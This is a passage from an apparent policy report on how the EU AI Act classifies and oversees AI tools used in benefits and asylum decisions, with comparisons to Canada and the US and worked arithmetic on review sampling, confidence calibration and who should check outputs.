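- **Policing:** assessing a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during investigations.
- **Migration:** detecting lies, assessing the risk a traveller poses, identifying people, and helping to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.
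- **Justice:** helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts.

The list also covers private firms that do this work on an authority's behalf. Lawyers who use AI to prepare a client's case fall outside it, because they don't act for the court.

The list is exhaustive, so an output outside it carries no high-risk duties, however much it matters to the person. The European Commission leaves out tax remission, for example, because it does not regard this as a benefit or service. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, points to a wider gap. One of its recitals accepts that biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications can restrict people's rights, and gives these tools as an example of systems outside the high-risk category. The Act therefore gives less protection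 to a fisherman who loses his licence, and may lose his living, than to someone who claims a small housing benefit.

A system stays on the list even if a caseworker approves its outputs. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, the safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply when a person actually makes the decision.

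### Exceptions for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can still escape the category if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reproduces this wording from Article 6(3). The provider may rely on the exception if it intends the system for one of these tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
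- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as correcting the grammar of a finished decision;
- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, provided that the system does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review;
- a preparatory task, such as indexing documents before an official assesses them.

No exception is available to a system that profiles people.

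The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can request this documentation, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and impose penalties if it misclassified the system to avoid them. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty but shortened the entry, which no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons. Entries for police and asylum systems go into a non-public section of the database, so an asylum seeker's lawyer can't look up why a provider considers its interview summariser exempt.

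### How the draft guidelines treat summaries and drafts

The European Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026. In September, its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still presented them as a draft, with a consultation period ending on 23 July. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that there is no formal timetable for adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The draft is still the best available guide to how regulators are likely to read the exceptions.

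Systems that draft decisions mostly count as high-risk. The European Commission includes systems that draft the reasoning of a judgment and systems that fill in templates for small claims. A system that recommends an outcome to a benefits caseworker is also high-risk, even though the caseworker makes the decision.

The draft treats summaries more leniently. In one of its examples, a tool summarises medical reports for a case handler, who then grants or refuses healthcare benefits. The European Commission exempts the tool because it only summarises and the case handler "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding. A tool that only summarised Mrs Lind's medical letters would probably be exempt on the same grounds.

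This reasoning is close to circular. The exemption depends on someone reading the reports, but once the system is exempt, the Act's high-risk rules no longer require the office to give that person the training and authority to supervise it. The Commission also warns that a provider can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement, which it accepts only as evidence that the task is procedural or preparatory. In practice, that evidence could be one sentence in the instructions telling caseworkers to read the originals.

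The draft is stricter about tools that sort files. A tool that organises an asylum file is exempt if it neither omits documents nor ranks them by importance, but one that labels documents "less useful" is not performing a narrow procedural task. Yet reducing 60 pages to one also treats most of the text as less useful, even without a label. The Commission could answer that the full reports remain in the file, but this only helps reviewers who read them, as Carla does. Ben reads only the summary.

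Courts may face a stricter rule. The European Commission's draft places plain transcription of hearings outside the list, but says this could change if the system also summarises or selects the key arguments. It does not explain why choosing the main points for a judge should be riskier than choosing them for a benefits official.

With one exempt tool for courts, the judge drafts the decision first, which reverses the usual order. The system then compares the draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft does not address, but it may not suggest the answers. A benefits office could use a similar check after a caseworker had written her decision, and it might well find a medical letter she had overlooked.

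### One chatbot on one afternoon

Suppose a caseworker asks a general-purpose chatbot to translate an application from Polish, find a claimant's date of birth in his file, and identify the legal provisions that govern disability allowances. Going by the European Commission's examples, tools built for any of these tasks would be exempt. The caseworker then asks whether a particular claimant meets the conditions in those provisions. A chatbot intended to answer that question is high-risk, because its answer bears directly on one person's eligibility.

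The caseworker used the same software throughout and changed only her questions. The Act, however, classifies whole systems by their intended purpose. For general-purpose systems, the European Commission looks at everything the provider has published about the product, including the instructions, terms of service and advertising. If these present the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the chatbot counts as high-risk. Forbidding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote that use.

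The classification also covers combinations of tools. An assistant that helps judge eligibility is high-risk as a whole, including a translation function that would not be high-risk on its own. The European Commission applies the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A function can have its own classification only if it is separable and the provider or office puts it into service independently, so two functions offered as buttons in one program would probably not qualify.

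An office that wants to keep translation outside the high-risk rules therefore has a reason to buy a separate translation tool. Such a tool would also be easier to supervise, since the office could test it on one task.

### When the office becomes the provider

Providers of general-purpose chatbots have an incentive to exclude high-risk uses, because doing so consistently keeps their product out of the high-risk category. If a benefits office then uses such a chatbot to assess claims, the office can become the provider under Article 25.

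Under the article, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition expressly includes general-purpose systems. A benefits office could meet it by giving an ordinary chatbot standing instructions to recommend whether to grant each claim.

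As a provider, the office would have to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, keep technical documentation and design ways for people to oversee it. It would also have to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties suit a company that built the system, but an office that rents a chatbot over the internet may know little about the chatbot's training data and cannot control when the model changes.

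Article 25 normally obliges the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, and the European Parliament and Council have made breaches punishable by fines. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion can therefore leave the office with the provider's duties and without the original provider's help. Without the exclusion, the original provider would have carried those duties itself, and the office would have remained a deployer. The office needs to settle whether the exclusion applies before it signs the contract.

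The law is less clear about a single caseworker who pastes a claim into the chatbot against office policy. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may cover such cases. A single lapse is weak evidence that the office changed the system's purpose, but a prompt template that managers circulate or a routine they knowingly tolerate is strong evidence.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

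Provider's documents describe a system in general. Under Article 27, a public body must also assess what a high-risk system could do to people's fundamental rights in its own work before using it for the first time. The assessment covers:

- the process in which the office will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer;
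- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the office will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The benefits office knows things the chatbot's developer does not, such as how many claimants have a lawyer and how many letters each caseworker approves. If the office states in its assessment that caseworkers read every file, an auditor can check that claim against the target of 80 letters a day.

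The office must send its results to the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead. Article 27 doesn't apply to an exempt system. An office with a stand-alone summariser may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, but that assessment concerns the handling of personal data and may not cover what the summaries leave out.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

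None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Articles 25 and 27 are in the postponed part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

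The lawmakers cited delays with technical standards and national authorities as reasons. Progress since then has been slow. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Public authorities may have even longer to comply. The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council explain that later copies of the same model are treated the same way, as long as the design stays the same. If replacing a chatbot's underlying language model isn't a significant change, a benefits office could make that replacement and keep using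 its existing chatbot on claims until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules. Data protection law and the ordinary rules on official decisions apply in the meantime.

### Selecting by consequence in Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. Before using a system, the department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the technology and the data. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I for decisions with minor, easily reversed effects to Level IV for decisions with very serious, irreversible effects. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

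A fishing licence would count under this approach because the questionnaire covers people's economic interests. One weakness is that the scoring gives departments credit for having precautions but does not measure how well they work. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, its impact score falls by 15%. A system that starts at 55% of the maximum drops to about 47%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. No person then has to make the final decision, although the applicant stands to lose as much as before. The precautions may justify this if they reduce errors.

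The US federal government uses one broad category, "high-impact" AI, which the White House budget office defined in an April 2025 memorandum (M-25-21). It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to important government services. As in the EU, a system stays in the category even if a human oversees it. Agencies must test a high-impact system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements.

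The phrase "principal basis" raises the same difficulty as "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA judgment. A chatbot's summary is arguably the principal basis for an official's decision if she reads only the summary, but probably not if she also reads the full file. An agency can't classify the tool correctly unless it knows how its officials work.

A list of uses lets a company check, before it sells a system, which rules it must meet. A test based on consequences catches decisions that were mistakenly left off a list, but it relies on each public body to judge its own project, and the body may prefer the answer that means less work.

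### Four tasks in an asylum office

Suppose an asylum office in an EU country uses one chatbot to translate a leaflet about the asylum procedure, summarise interviews, assess whether applicants are credible and draft refusals. The table classifies each task under the draft guidelines as if a separate tool performed it.

| Task | Classification | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the leaflet | Probably outside the list | Applicants miss a deadline |
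| Summarise an interview | Exempt if neutral | The official never learns of a decisive event |
| Assess credibility | High-risk | The office disbelieves a true account |
| Draft a refusal | High-risk | The applicant receives a false reason |

A single assistant does all this work, so the whole assistant is high-risk and the summaries lose their exemption. If the office bought four independent tools instead, only the last two would be high-risk.

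The leaflet resembles one of the European Commission's examples, a chatbot that answers applicants' common questions and guides them to the right forms. The chatbot falls outside the list because it does not help the authority examine anyone's claim. The Canadian and US tests would probably not cover the leaflet either, since no official bases a decision on it. But if a translation turns "ten days" into "ten weeks", every reader of that language could lose the right to appeal. A competent translator should therefore check the translation once before the office prints it.

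The credibility assessment is a clear case, because the official relies on it when deciding whom to believe. Refusals are nearly as clear. The one exception is that a tool may correct the grammar and harmonise the terms of a complete decision the official has already written. The exception does not apply if she types "refuse, dates don't match" and the chatbot produces two pages of reasons, because the chatbot has then formulated grounds she never stated.

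For interviews, the European Commission exempts "neutral summaries for the file". The tool may not add anything the applicant didn't say, assess credibility, link the statements to the law, advise on next steps or suggest an outcome. These conditions all concern what a summary contains, so they do little to prevent omissions. Suppose an applicant describes her arrest at a demonstration and her release the next day, and later adds that police came looking for her at her sister's house after she had fled. The summary reports the arrest and release accurately and neutrally but omits the visit. This omission could decide the case, because an official who reads only the summary may conclude that the police had lost interest in her and that she can safely return.

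A summary can also create a contradiction. The applicant says the arrest was "in spring, perhaps May", but the summary gives only May, and her visa form gives April. The European Commission also exempts tools that highlight verbatim differences between a person's statements. If such a tool compares the form with the summary instead of the transcript, it will flag a conflict that the applicant's own words don't support. The official should check the transcript before putting any inconsistency to the applicant or relying on it in a refusal.

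The UK is outside the AI Act, but the Home Office's 2025 evaluation of its interview summaries helps to show the scale of the problem. In the pilot, 9% of summaries were faulty, and officials saved 23 minutes per case. At those rates, 1,000 summaries would save officials about 383 hours, but 90 faulty summaries would reach them if nobody screened for errors first.

The pilot can't show how many of those 90 would have led to a wrong decision, because officials received only summaries that specialists had screened. The same screening limits the Home Office's finding on the quality of decisions. It would also cancel out the time saved if it took an average of 23 minutes per summary.

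## Choosing what to review when there is too much

Checking every output can use up the time an AI system saves, as the Home Office's asylum pilot suggests. An office with too few reviewers can instead check a random sample, the outputs that look risky, or only the decisions people complain about.

### What each policy protects

If the office reviews everything, each affected person has some chance that a reviewer will catch a mistake in their case. The law may also require full review, because the ICO's draft guidance does not accept spot checks as human involvement in the decisions nobody checked. An office that wants to check only some drafts therefore needs either legal authority to automate the others or caseworkers who properly decide each claim before a second person checks a selection.

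If 2% of the drafts in a random sample are wrong, the error rate among the rest is probably similar, and managers can use it to decide whether to repair the chatbot or stop using it. But sampling does not help a person whose case is not selected. If the office reviews one draft in ten, there is a 90% chance that nobody checks Mrs Lind's refusal.

Selecting cases for review by risk protects people whose cases resemble those in which the office expects mistakes. Reviewers can correct many more errors per hour this way than by checking a random sample, but the kinds of error that the office did not anticipate can get through every time.

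Review on complaint protects people who notice a mistake and can contest it. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, warns that children, people in precarious financial situations and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge automated decisions. Many benefit claimants belong to at least one of these groups. Unlike the other policies, though, review on complaint gives the reviewer information from the claimant, who may point straight to the document that the summary left out.

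### The arithmetic for 50,000 drafts

Suppose the benefits office produces 50,000 drafts a year and 2% of them, or 1,000, are wrong. Each check takes six minutes, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the drafts they check. These figures are illustrative.

As in the earlier formula, *p* is the share of drafts that are wrong and *d* is the catch rate. The office produces *N* drafts and checks a share *f* of them. Under risk selection, the selected drafts contain a share *s* of all the errors. Under review on complaint, a share *c* (assumed to be one in five) of the people with a wrong decision complain.

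| Policy | Errors left | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | *Np*(1 − *d*) | 400 | 5,000 |
| Review a random tenth | *Np*(1 − *fd*) | 940 | 500 |
| Review a risk-selected tenth with 60% of the errors | *Np*(1 − *sd*) | 640 | 500 |
| Review on complaint | *Np*(1 − *cd*) | 880 | Depends on the number of complaints |

Full review takes about three caseworkers a year and corrects 600 errors. The random tenth contains 100 errors, of which reviewers correct 60. Under either policy, each correction takes a little over eight hours of work. The risk-selected tenth contains 600 errors, and reviewers correct 360 of them, which takes about 1.4 hours per correction. If the office waits for complaints, at least 800 errors remain because nobody reports them.

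The table leaves out the correct drafts that reviewers spoil. When these are counted, reviewing a risk-selected share can reduce errors even where reviewing everything would add them. At the 3% wrongful override rate from the earlier example, full review would spoil 1,470 drafts and leave 1,870 errors, up from the original 1,000. Reviewing the random tenth would leave 1,087. Reviewing the risk-selected tenth would leave just 772, because 12% of its drafts are wrong, and these reviewers fix more drafts than they spoil only when more than about 4.8% are wrong.

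The result depends heavily on the assumption that the selected tenth contains 60% of the errors. If the selection rule is no better than chance, the tenth will contain about 10% of them, and the office will be reviewing a random sample while believing it is targeted.

### What a sample can show

When reviewers check *n* randomly chosen drafts, the chance that they find at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

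Here *pd* is the chance that a given draft is wrong and the reviewer notices, which is 1.2% in the example. The chance of finding at least one error is about 45% with 50 checks, 70% with 100 and 97% with 300. A rarer fault is much harder to find. If the chatbot misreads one unusual type of pension and so gets one draft in 1,000 wrong, 300 checks have only a 16% chance of exposing the fault, and the office would need about 5,000 checks for a 95% chance. Meanwhile, about 50 people a year would receive wrong decisions.

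A review that finds no errors can only limit how high the error rate is likely to be. If reviewers who catch every error check 300 drafts and find none, the office can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% or more they would find no errors less than 5% of the time. In 50,000 drafts, that still allows for almost 500 errors. If the reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.7%. If they catch every error and find one in the 300 drafts, it is about 1.6%.

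The precision of a sample depends mainly on how many drafts it includes, not on what share of the total they make up. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen drafts without missing any errors and find 20, the true error rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%, whether the office issues 50,000 letters or 500,000. Reviewing a random tenth is therefore an awkward compromise for this office, because it is more than the office needs for most measurements and still leaves nine people in ten without the protection of a review.

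Measuring the error rate also needs more careful checks than daily review does. Reviewers who miss 40% of errors would find only 60 of the 100 errors in the random tenth, and would report an error rate of 1.2% instead of 2%. The office could give a smaller sample to two experienced people with plenty of time, or it could separately measure the share of errors that reviewers catch and use that to correct the figure.

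American states already use both kinds of review for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. Auditors re-examine a random sample of cases in depth and interview the recipients again (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves. To lower their rates, some states ask experienced staff to check selected cases briefly before payment. One state found that a check limited to income took under five minutes.

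### Deciding which outputs are risky

Some errors do much more damage than others, so an office can rank drafts for review by multiplying the chance that each is wrong by a rough score for the harm an error would cause. A fraud accusation with a 1% chance of error and a harm score of 50 then ranks above a change-of-address letter with a 10% chance and a score of 1. The harm scores are value judgements, so managers should set them openly and not leave them to the software supplier.

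The harm score should be higher for mistakes that are harder to reverse. An office can pay a missed allowance late, but it may be unable to undo an eviction caused by the missing money. Vulnerable claimants also deserve priority, because a mistake does more damage to someone with no savings, who is also less likely to complain.

Reviewers have good reason to check refusals before grants. A wrong refusal may leave someone without support. Someone wrongly paid has the money, though having to repay it later can also cause hardship. If 10,000 of the 50,000 drafts are refusals, checking every refusal would take 1,000 hours. The rule is also easy to explain and does not require predicting where the errors are.

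Financial incentives can steer selection away from wrongful denials and terminations. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis by the Better Government Lab, notes that states pay no penalty for wrongly denying or ending food aid. The random sample behind the payment error rate also comes only from households that receive SNAP, so it includes no families that the state wrongly turned away. A model trained on that sample may be good at finding overpayments but useless for finding cases like Mrs Lind's.

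Reviewers can use a risk score to choose which file to open, but not where to look in it. Chohlas-Wood simulated an alternative in which a language model compares the documents with the caseworker's entries and flags discrepancies. In the simulation, checking a flag took five minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time, while checking one part of a file without a flag took ten minutes and succeeded 50% of the time. Of 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, risk scores alone brought 25 below it, flags alone 19, and the two together 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both got a jurisdiction below the threshold, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

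These results depend partly on the assumed times and success rates, and nobody has yet shown that a language model can flag SNAP errors this well. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, the advantage of combining the two methods remained in most jurisdictions. The simulation also assumed that flags could not reveal income an applicant never declared, and that reviewers checked only the flags in flagged files. A real caseworker may likewise resolve a flagged wage discrepancy and close the file without noticing that a medical letter is missing from the summary.

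### Using the model's own confidence

Reviewers can easily ask a chatbot how sure it is, but its stated confidence helps them choose what to review only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the model is right, does not guarantee this. A chatbot that attached "98%" to every draft in the example would be perfectly calibrated, but the office could not use that figure to decide which drafts to review.

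Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found nearly this problem in a small open model. Across 10,705 questions, the model's stated confidence took only eight values. The scores looked well calibrated, but no cut-off separated out a group of answers that was 90% correct. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. At a cut-off where 95% of the accepted answers were right, the classifier accepted 62% of all answers, and 43% of those left for human review were wrong, compared with 19% overall. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the share it could accept at the same accuracy fell to 21%. An office that rents a closed chatbot usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it couldn't use this method.

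Larger models do better, though unevenly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several companies. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on some easy ones, which makes their stated confidence less useful to an office trying to find its hard cases. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on how closely their stated probabilities matched the results. The best two performed about as well as the one human tester, while five did worse than someone would by guessing every answer and stating the true odds of being right. One of Google's newest models in the test came last, so an update can make stated confidence less reliable.

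The same model's confidence can also be reliable on one task and unreliable on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was almost perfectly calibrated at spotting such portraits. In a question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), however, it gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. In one set of 123 such answers, its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely in that test. But on police crash reports, *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found GPT-5.6-sol well calibrated and Claude Fable 5.1 poorly calibrated.

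Chatbots can also make confident mistakes on legal questions. The Indian study *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested three chatbots on 60 contract cases and counted wrong verdicts given with a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. The rate of these errors was 6.7% for ChatGPT and 31.7% for Meta AI. The study instructed the chatbots to answer as a senior judge, which may have made them sound more confident.

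An office can't look up how reliable its chatbot's confidence is. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models released after GPT-4 and found no calibration figures in any of them. The office would have to measure calibration in its own tests on old claims.

On this evidence, a model's stated confidence is not reliable enough to exempt a draft from review, though low confidence can still be a good reason to review one. Omissions are a particular danger. If a summary leaves out the second doctor's letter, a refusal based on that summary will still be consistent with it and may well receive a high confidence score.

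Some offices may prefer to have a second model check the first. In the American case law test in *Commit or Abstain?*, wrong citations fell by half when a language model's answer was accepted only if a separate decision model agreed. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful reason to call in a person, but agreement is less reassuring than it seems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 mistakes that one model had made with high confidence on a grading task. Three other models repeated the wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 18 expected if their errors were independent.

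### Sampling the drafts that nobody selected

Under risk selection, 45,000 of the 50,000 drafts go out unchecked, and in the example 400 of them are wrong. The office can't discover this from the selected drafts, where the error rate is 12%. It also can't notice a new kind of mistake by the chatbot if the selection rule never picks drafts containing it. Worse, if the office uses its reviewers' corrections to update the rule, the rule will keep selecting the same kinds of drafts.

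The office can fix this by also checking a random sample of the unselected drafts. If it draws 1,000 of the 45,000, each sampled draft represents 45. Thorough checks would find about nine errors, which suggests that roughly 400 got past the selection rule. Chance could put that estimate anywhere from under 200 to over 700, so if the office needs a more precise figure, it should combine results over several years or draw a larger sample. At six minutes each, the 1,000 checks add 100 hours, and thorough checks would take longer.

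Reviewers have to weight each result by the number of drafts it represents. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which the true average is 0.5, but an auditor who looks almost only at the high-scoring half of cases estimates about 0.75. For the same reason, every draft needs some chance of selection, however safe it looks.

A model's stated confidence helps reviewers choose which answers to check, even if it is badly calibrated. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped a model's answers by confidence, sampled at random within each group and weighted the results by group size. With 200 checks in total, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when larger groups received proportionally more checks, and by 4.6 points when every group received the same number. A plain random sample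 of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, so the gain from grouping was modest.

Sampling only the unselected drafts saves some work if the only aim is to find what the selection missed. In a worked example in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), about 70% of the items were unselected, and 300 checks among them gave the same assurance as 431 checks spread over all the items. The benefits office would save only about a tenth of its checks, because 90% of its drafts are unselected.

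### When one group gets fewer checks

A selection rule can look good on average and still protect some people much less than others. Suppose the 50,000 drafts concern two groups of equal size, with 500 errors in each group's drafts. The risk-selected tenth contains 400 of the first group's errors but only 200 of the second's. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, which leaves 260 in the first group and 380 in the second. The total is still 640, so a manager who looks only at the total would miss the difference between the groups.

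This could happen if the rule relies on the chatbot's confidence and the chatbot is overconfident about claims from people whose documents are in another language. It could also happen if the office uses past complaints to work out where errors occur, since the files of people who rarely complain would appear to have few errors.

Extra checks can also disadvantage people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines rules that treat uncertain predictions differently from more certain ones. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little data, such as borrowers with thin credit histories. If a lender withholds uncertain predictions and sends those applications to staff, these borrowers wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The researchers argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even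 though the threshold is the same for everyone. They consider it legally safer to show the reviewer every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones, but they do not know whether this leads to better decisions.

In a benefits office, a check before payment may delay the money or lead to another request for documents, so the office should compare groups on waiting times as well as errors. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* recommends testing a selection rule for bias on past cases before using it. Once the rule is in use, the random sample of unselected drafts must include enough cases from each group, because a sample of 1,000 with only 30 people from a small minority gives almost no information about that minority.

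### Sample sizes and override logs in UK audits

In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO expects organisations to document how they test their AI systems, including the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the error rate they will tolerate. It does not prescribe a number of checks. An office that tolerates an error rate of 1% could justify a sample of 300 by the calculation above, but only if it expects to find no errors and its checks are close to perfect. It should also decide in advance what to do if the error rate is too high. The ICO suggests falling back on manual review.

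Organisations should also log each time a reviewer overrides the AI system, and the reasons. The reasons help to show whether one reviewer is making unusual decisions, which the ICO expects organisations to be able to re-review or overturn. The log can also help organisations select cases for review by risk. For example, if most overrides in March concern missing medical evidence, the office can start checking every refusal that gives this reason.

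An override log does not record the errors that reviewers missed, and an empty log may only mean that nobody read the drafts. The ICO expects reviewers to have manageable caseloads. At six minutes per check, a reviewer can check at most 75 drafts in a 7.5-hour day.

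## Who should do the checking

The caseworker who signs a refusal can check it, but a benefits office could also give the work to a specialist, a second caseworker, an outside body or the chatbot's provider, or show the output to the claimant. A good checker knows the case and the system, has enough time, can override the output and has no stake in approving it. The table gives rough ratings of these six candidates on each point for Mrs Lind's refusal.

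| | Knows the case | Knows the system | Has time | Can override | Is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | No | Very well | Not for single claims | No, but can change the system | No |
| Caseworker | If she opens the file | A little | Rarely | Yes | Works to the office's targets |
| Specialist reviewer | If she opens the file | Well | For a sample | If the office allows it | Partly |
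| Second caseworker | If she opens the file | A little | At extra cost | Usually | Of her colleague only |
| Outside body | Only the cases it examines | Varies | For few cases | Sometimes, afterwards | Yes |
| Mrs Lind | Best of all | No | Yes | No | Of the office, but she has a stake |

The provider's engineers can notice that a new version of the chatbot drops more documents than the old one, and can fix the problem for every customer at once. But they have no power over Mrs Lind's claim and would need a good legal reason to read her medical letters.

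The caseworker has that power and can telephone Mrs Lind if something is unclear. Apart from lack of time, her main problem may be getting out of practice. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites research suggesting that people who rely on automation lose some of the skill they need to supervise it. An office could give caseworkers a few claims each a week to decide without the chatbot. This would keep them in practice and give the office something to compare its error rates with.

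*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, who have the background to judge an output, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. An oversight expert who has compared 500 summaries with their files may know that the chatbot often overlooks the last attachment. But she may not know that a change in the claimant's health last spring matters under the scheme's rules, so she and the caseworker would do better checking together.

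Mrs Lind could spot the missing letter within a minute if the office sent her a list of the documents behind the summary. She is also the only possible checker who knows about facts that never reached the file. But she cannot change the decision, and Green objects to oversight rules that put the burden on the affected person. A claimant's reading can supplement the office's own check, but the office can't rely on it when claimants are too ill or too worried to reply.

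### What the AI Act asks of the provider and the office

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems divide human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, or specify it before sale for the deployer to carry out.

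Overseers must be able to interpret and reverse the system's outputs, understand its limits, notice anomalies, decide not to use it in a given situation and stop it safely. For a chatbot that drafts refusals, a provider might supply page references, a button that sends a claim back for manual handling and a switch that stops the whole batch.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier). David, whose manager forbids him to override the chatbot, lacks the authority. Anna arguably lacks the support, since nobody can read 200 medical files in a day. The Article doesn't require the overseer to be the person who decides the claim, so the office could appoint a separate team.

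Corrêa and colleagues, legal researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, see a gap in this arrangement. The provider chooses most of the oversight measures without knowing how the office works, while the Act treats the office, which does know, mainly as the body that carries them out. Article 14 refers to technical tools such as interfaces but not to organisational measures such as smaller caseloads. The provider has to monitor its system after sale and can learn from deployers then, but Corrêa and colleagues want the two to talk before anyone uses the system. They also argue that the office's freedom to organise oversight implies a duty to define and test the overseers' tasks, though the Act does not say so expressly.

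In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests how deployers and providers could cooperate (AESIA, 2025). It recommends that the deployer identify what its work requires and test the system against those requirements before accepting it. The provider supplies the technical measures, including a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether staff accept them. The deployer would find it hard to plant convincing errors without the provider's help. The guide also recommends training everyone who works with the system and then testing what they have learned.

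One of its examples is a system that grants social aid. Officials see how often its past predictions were right and how consistently it treats similar families. The system also has to give a family the reason it refused their application and explain what would have to change for them to qualify. If the explanation is true, it helps the family check the decision too.

A European standard, EN 18229-1, should provide more detailed methods. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) described it in February as forthcoming. Until it comes out, providers and offices have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means.

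### Automation bias falls between the two

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, although the deployer controls several of its causes, such as workload and training. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this uneven split to EU product safety law, which focuses on whoever puts a product on the market.

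Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as only a duty to notify. A line under every draft saying that AI can make mistakes would take almost no effort to add and would probably change little. They argue that this isn't enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also read the two Articles together as requiring deployers to deal with the causes they control. They call this reading plausible, but no court has tested it yet.

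A provider could also make reviewers too distrustful of the AI. If the screen warns that every output may be wrong, reviewers will override more of them, and the provider can cite those overrides as proof that it has dealt with automation bias. The extra mistakes would harm the office and its claimants. If the warnings raised the illustrative reviewer's wrongful override rate from 3% to 5% and she still caught 60% of errors, her break-even point would rise from 4.8% to 7.7%.

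Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A single wrong approval proves little, since a reviewer can miss an error for many reasons. Psychologists usually detect automation bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, but few authorities would have the resources to re-enact an office's work. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine the conditions of review. For example, if time stamps show that Anna approved most of her letters within 20 seconds of opening them, an expert can draw a conclusion about her reviewing without knowing which letters were wrong.

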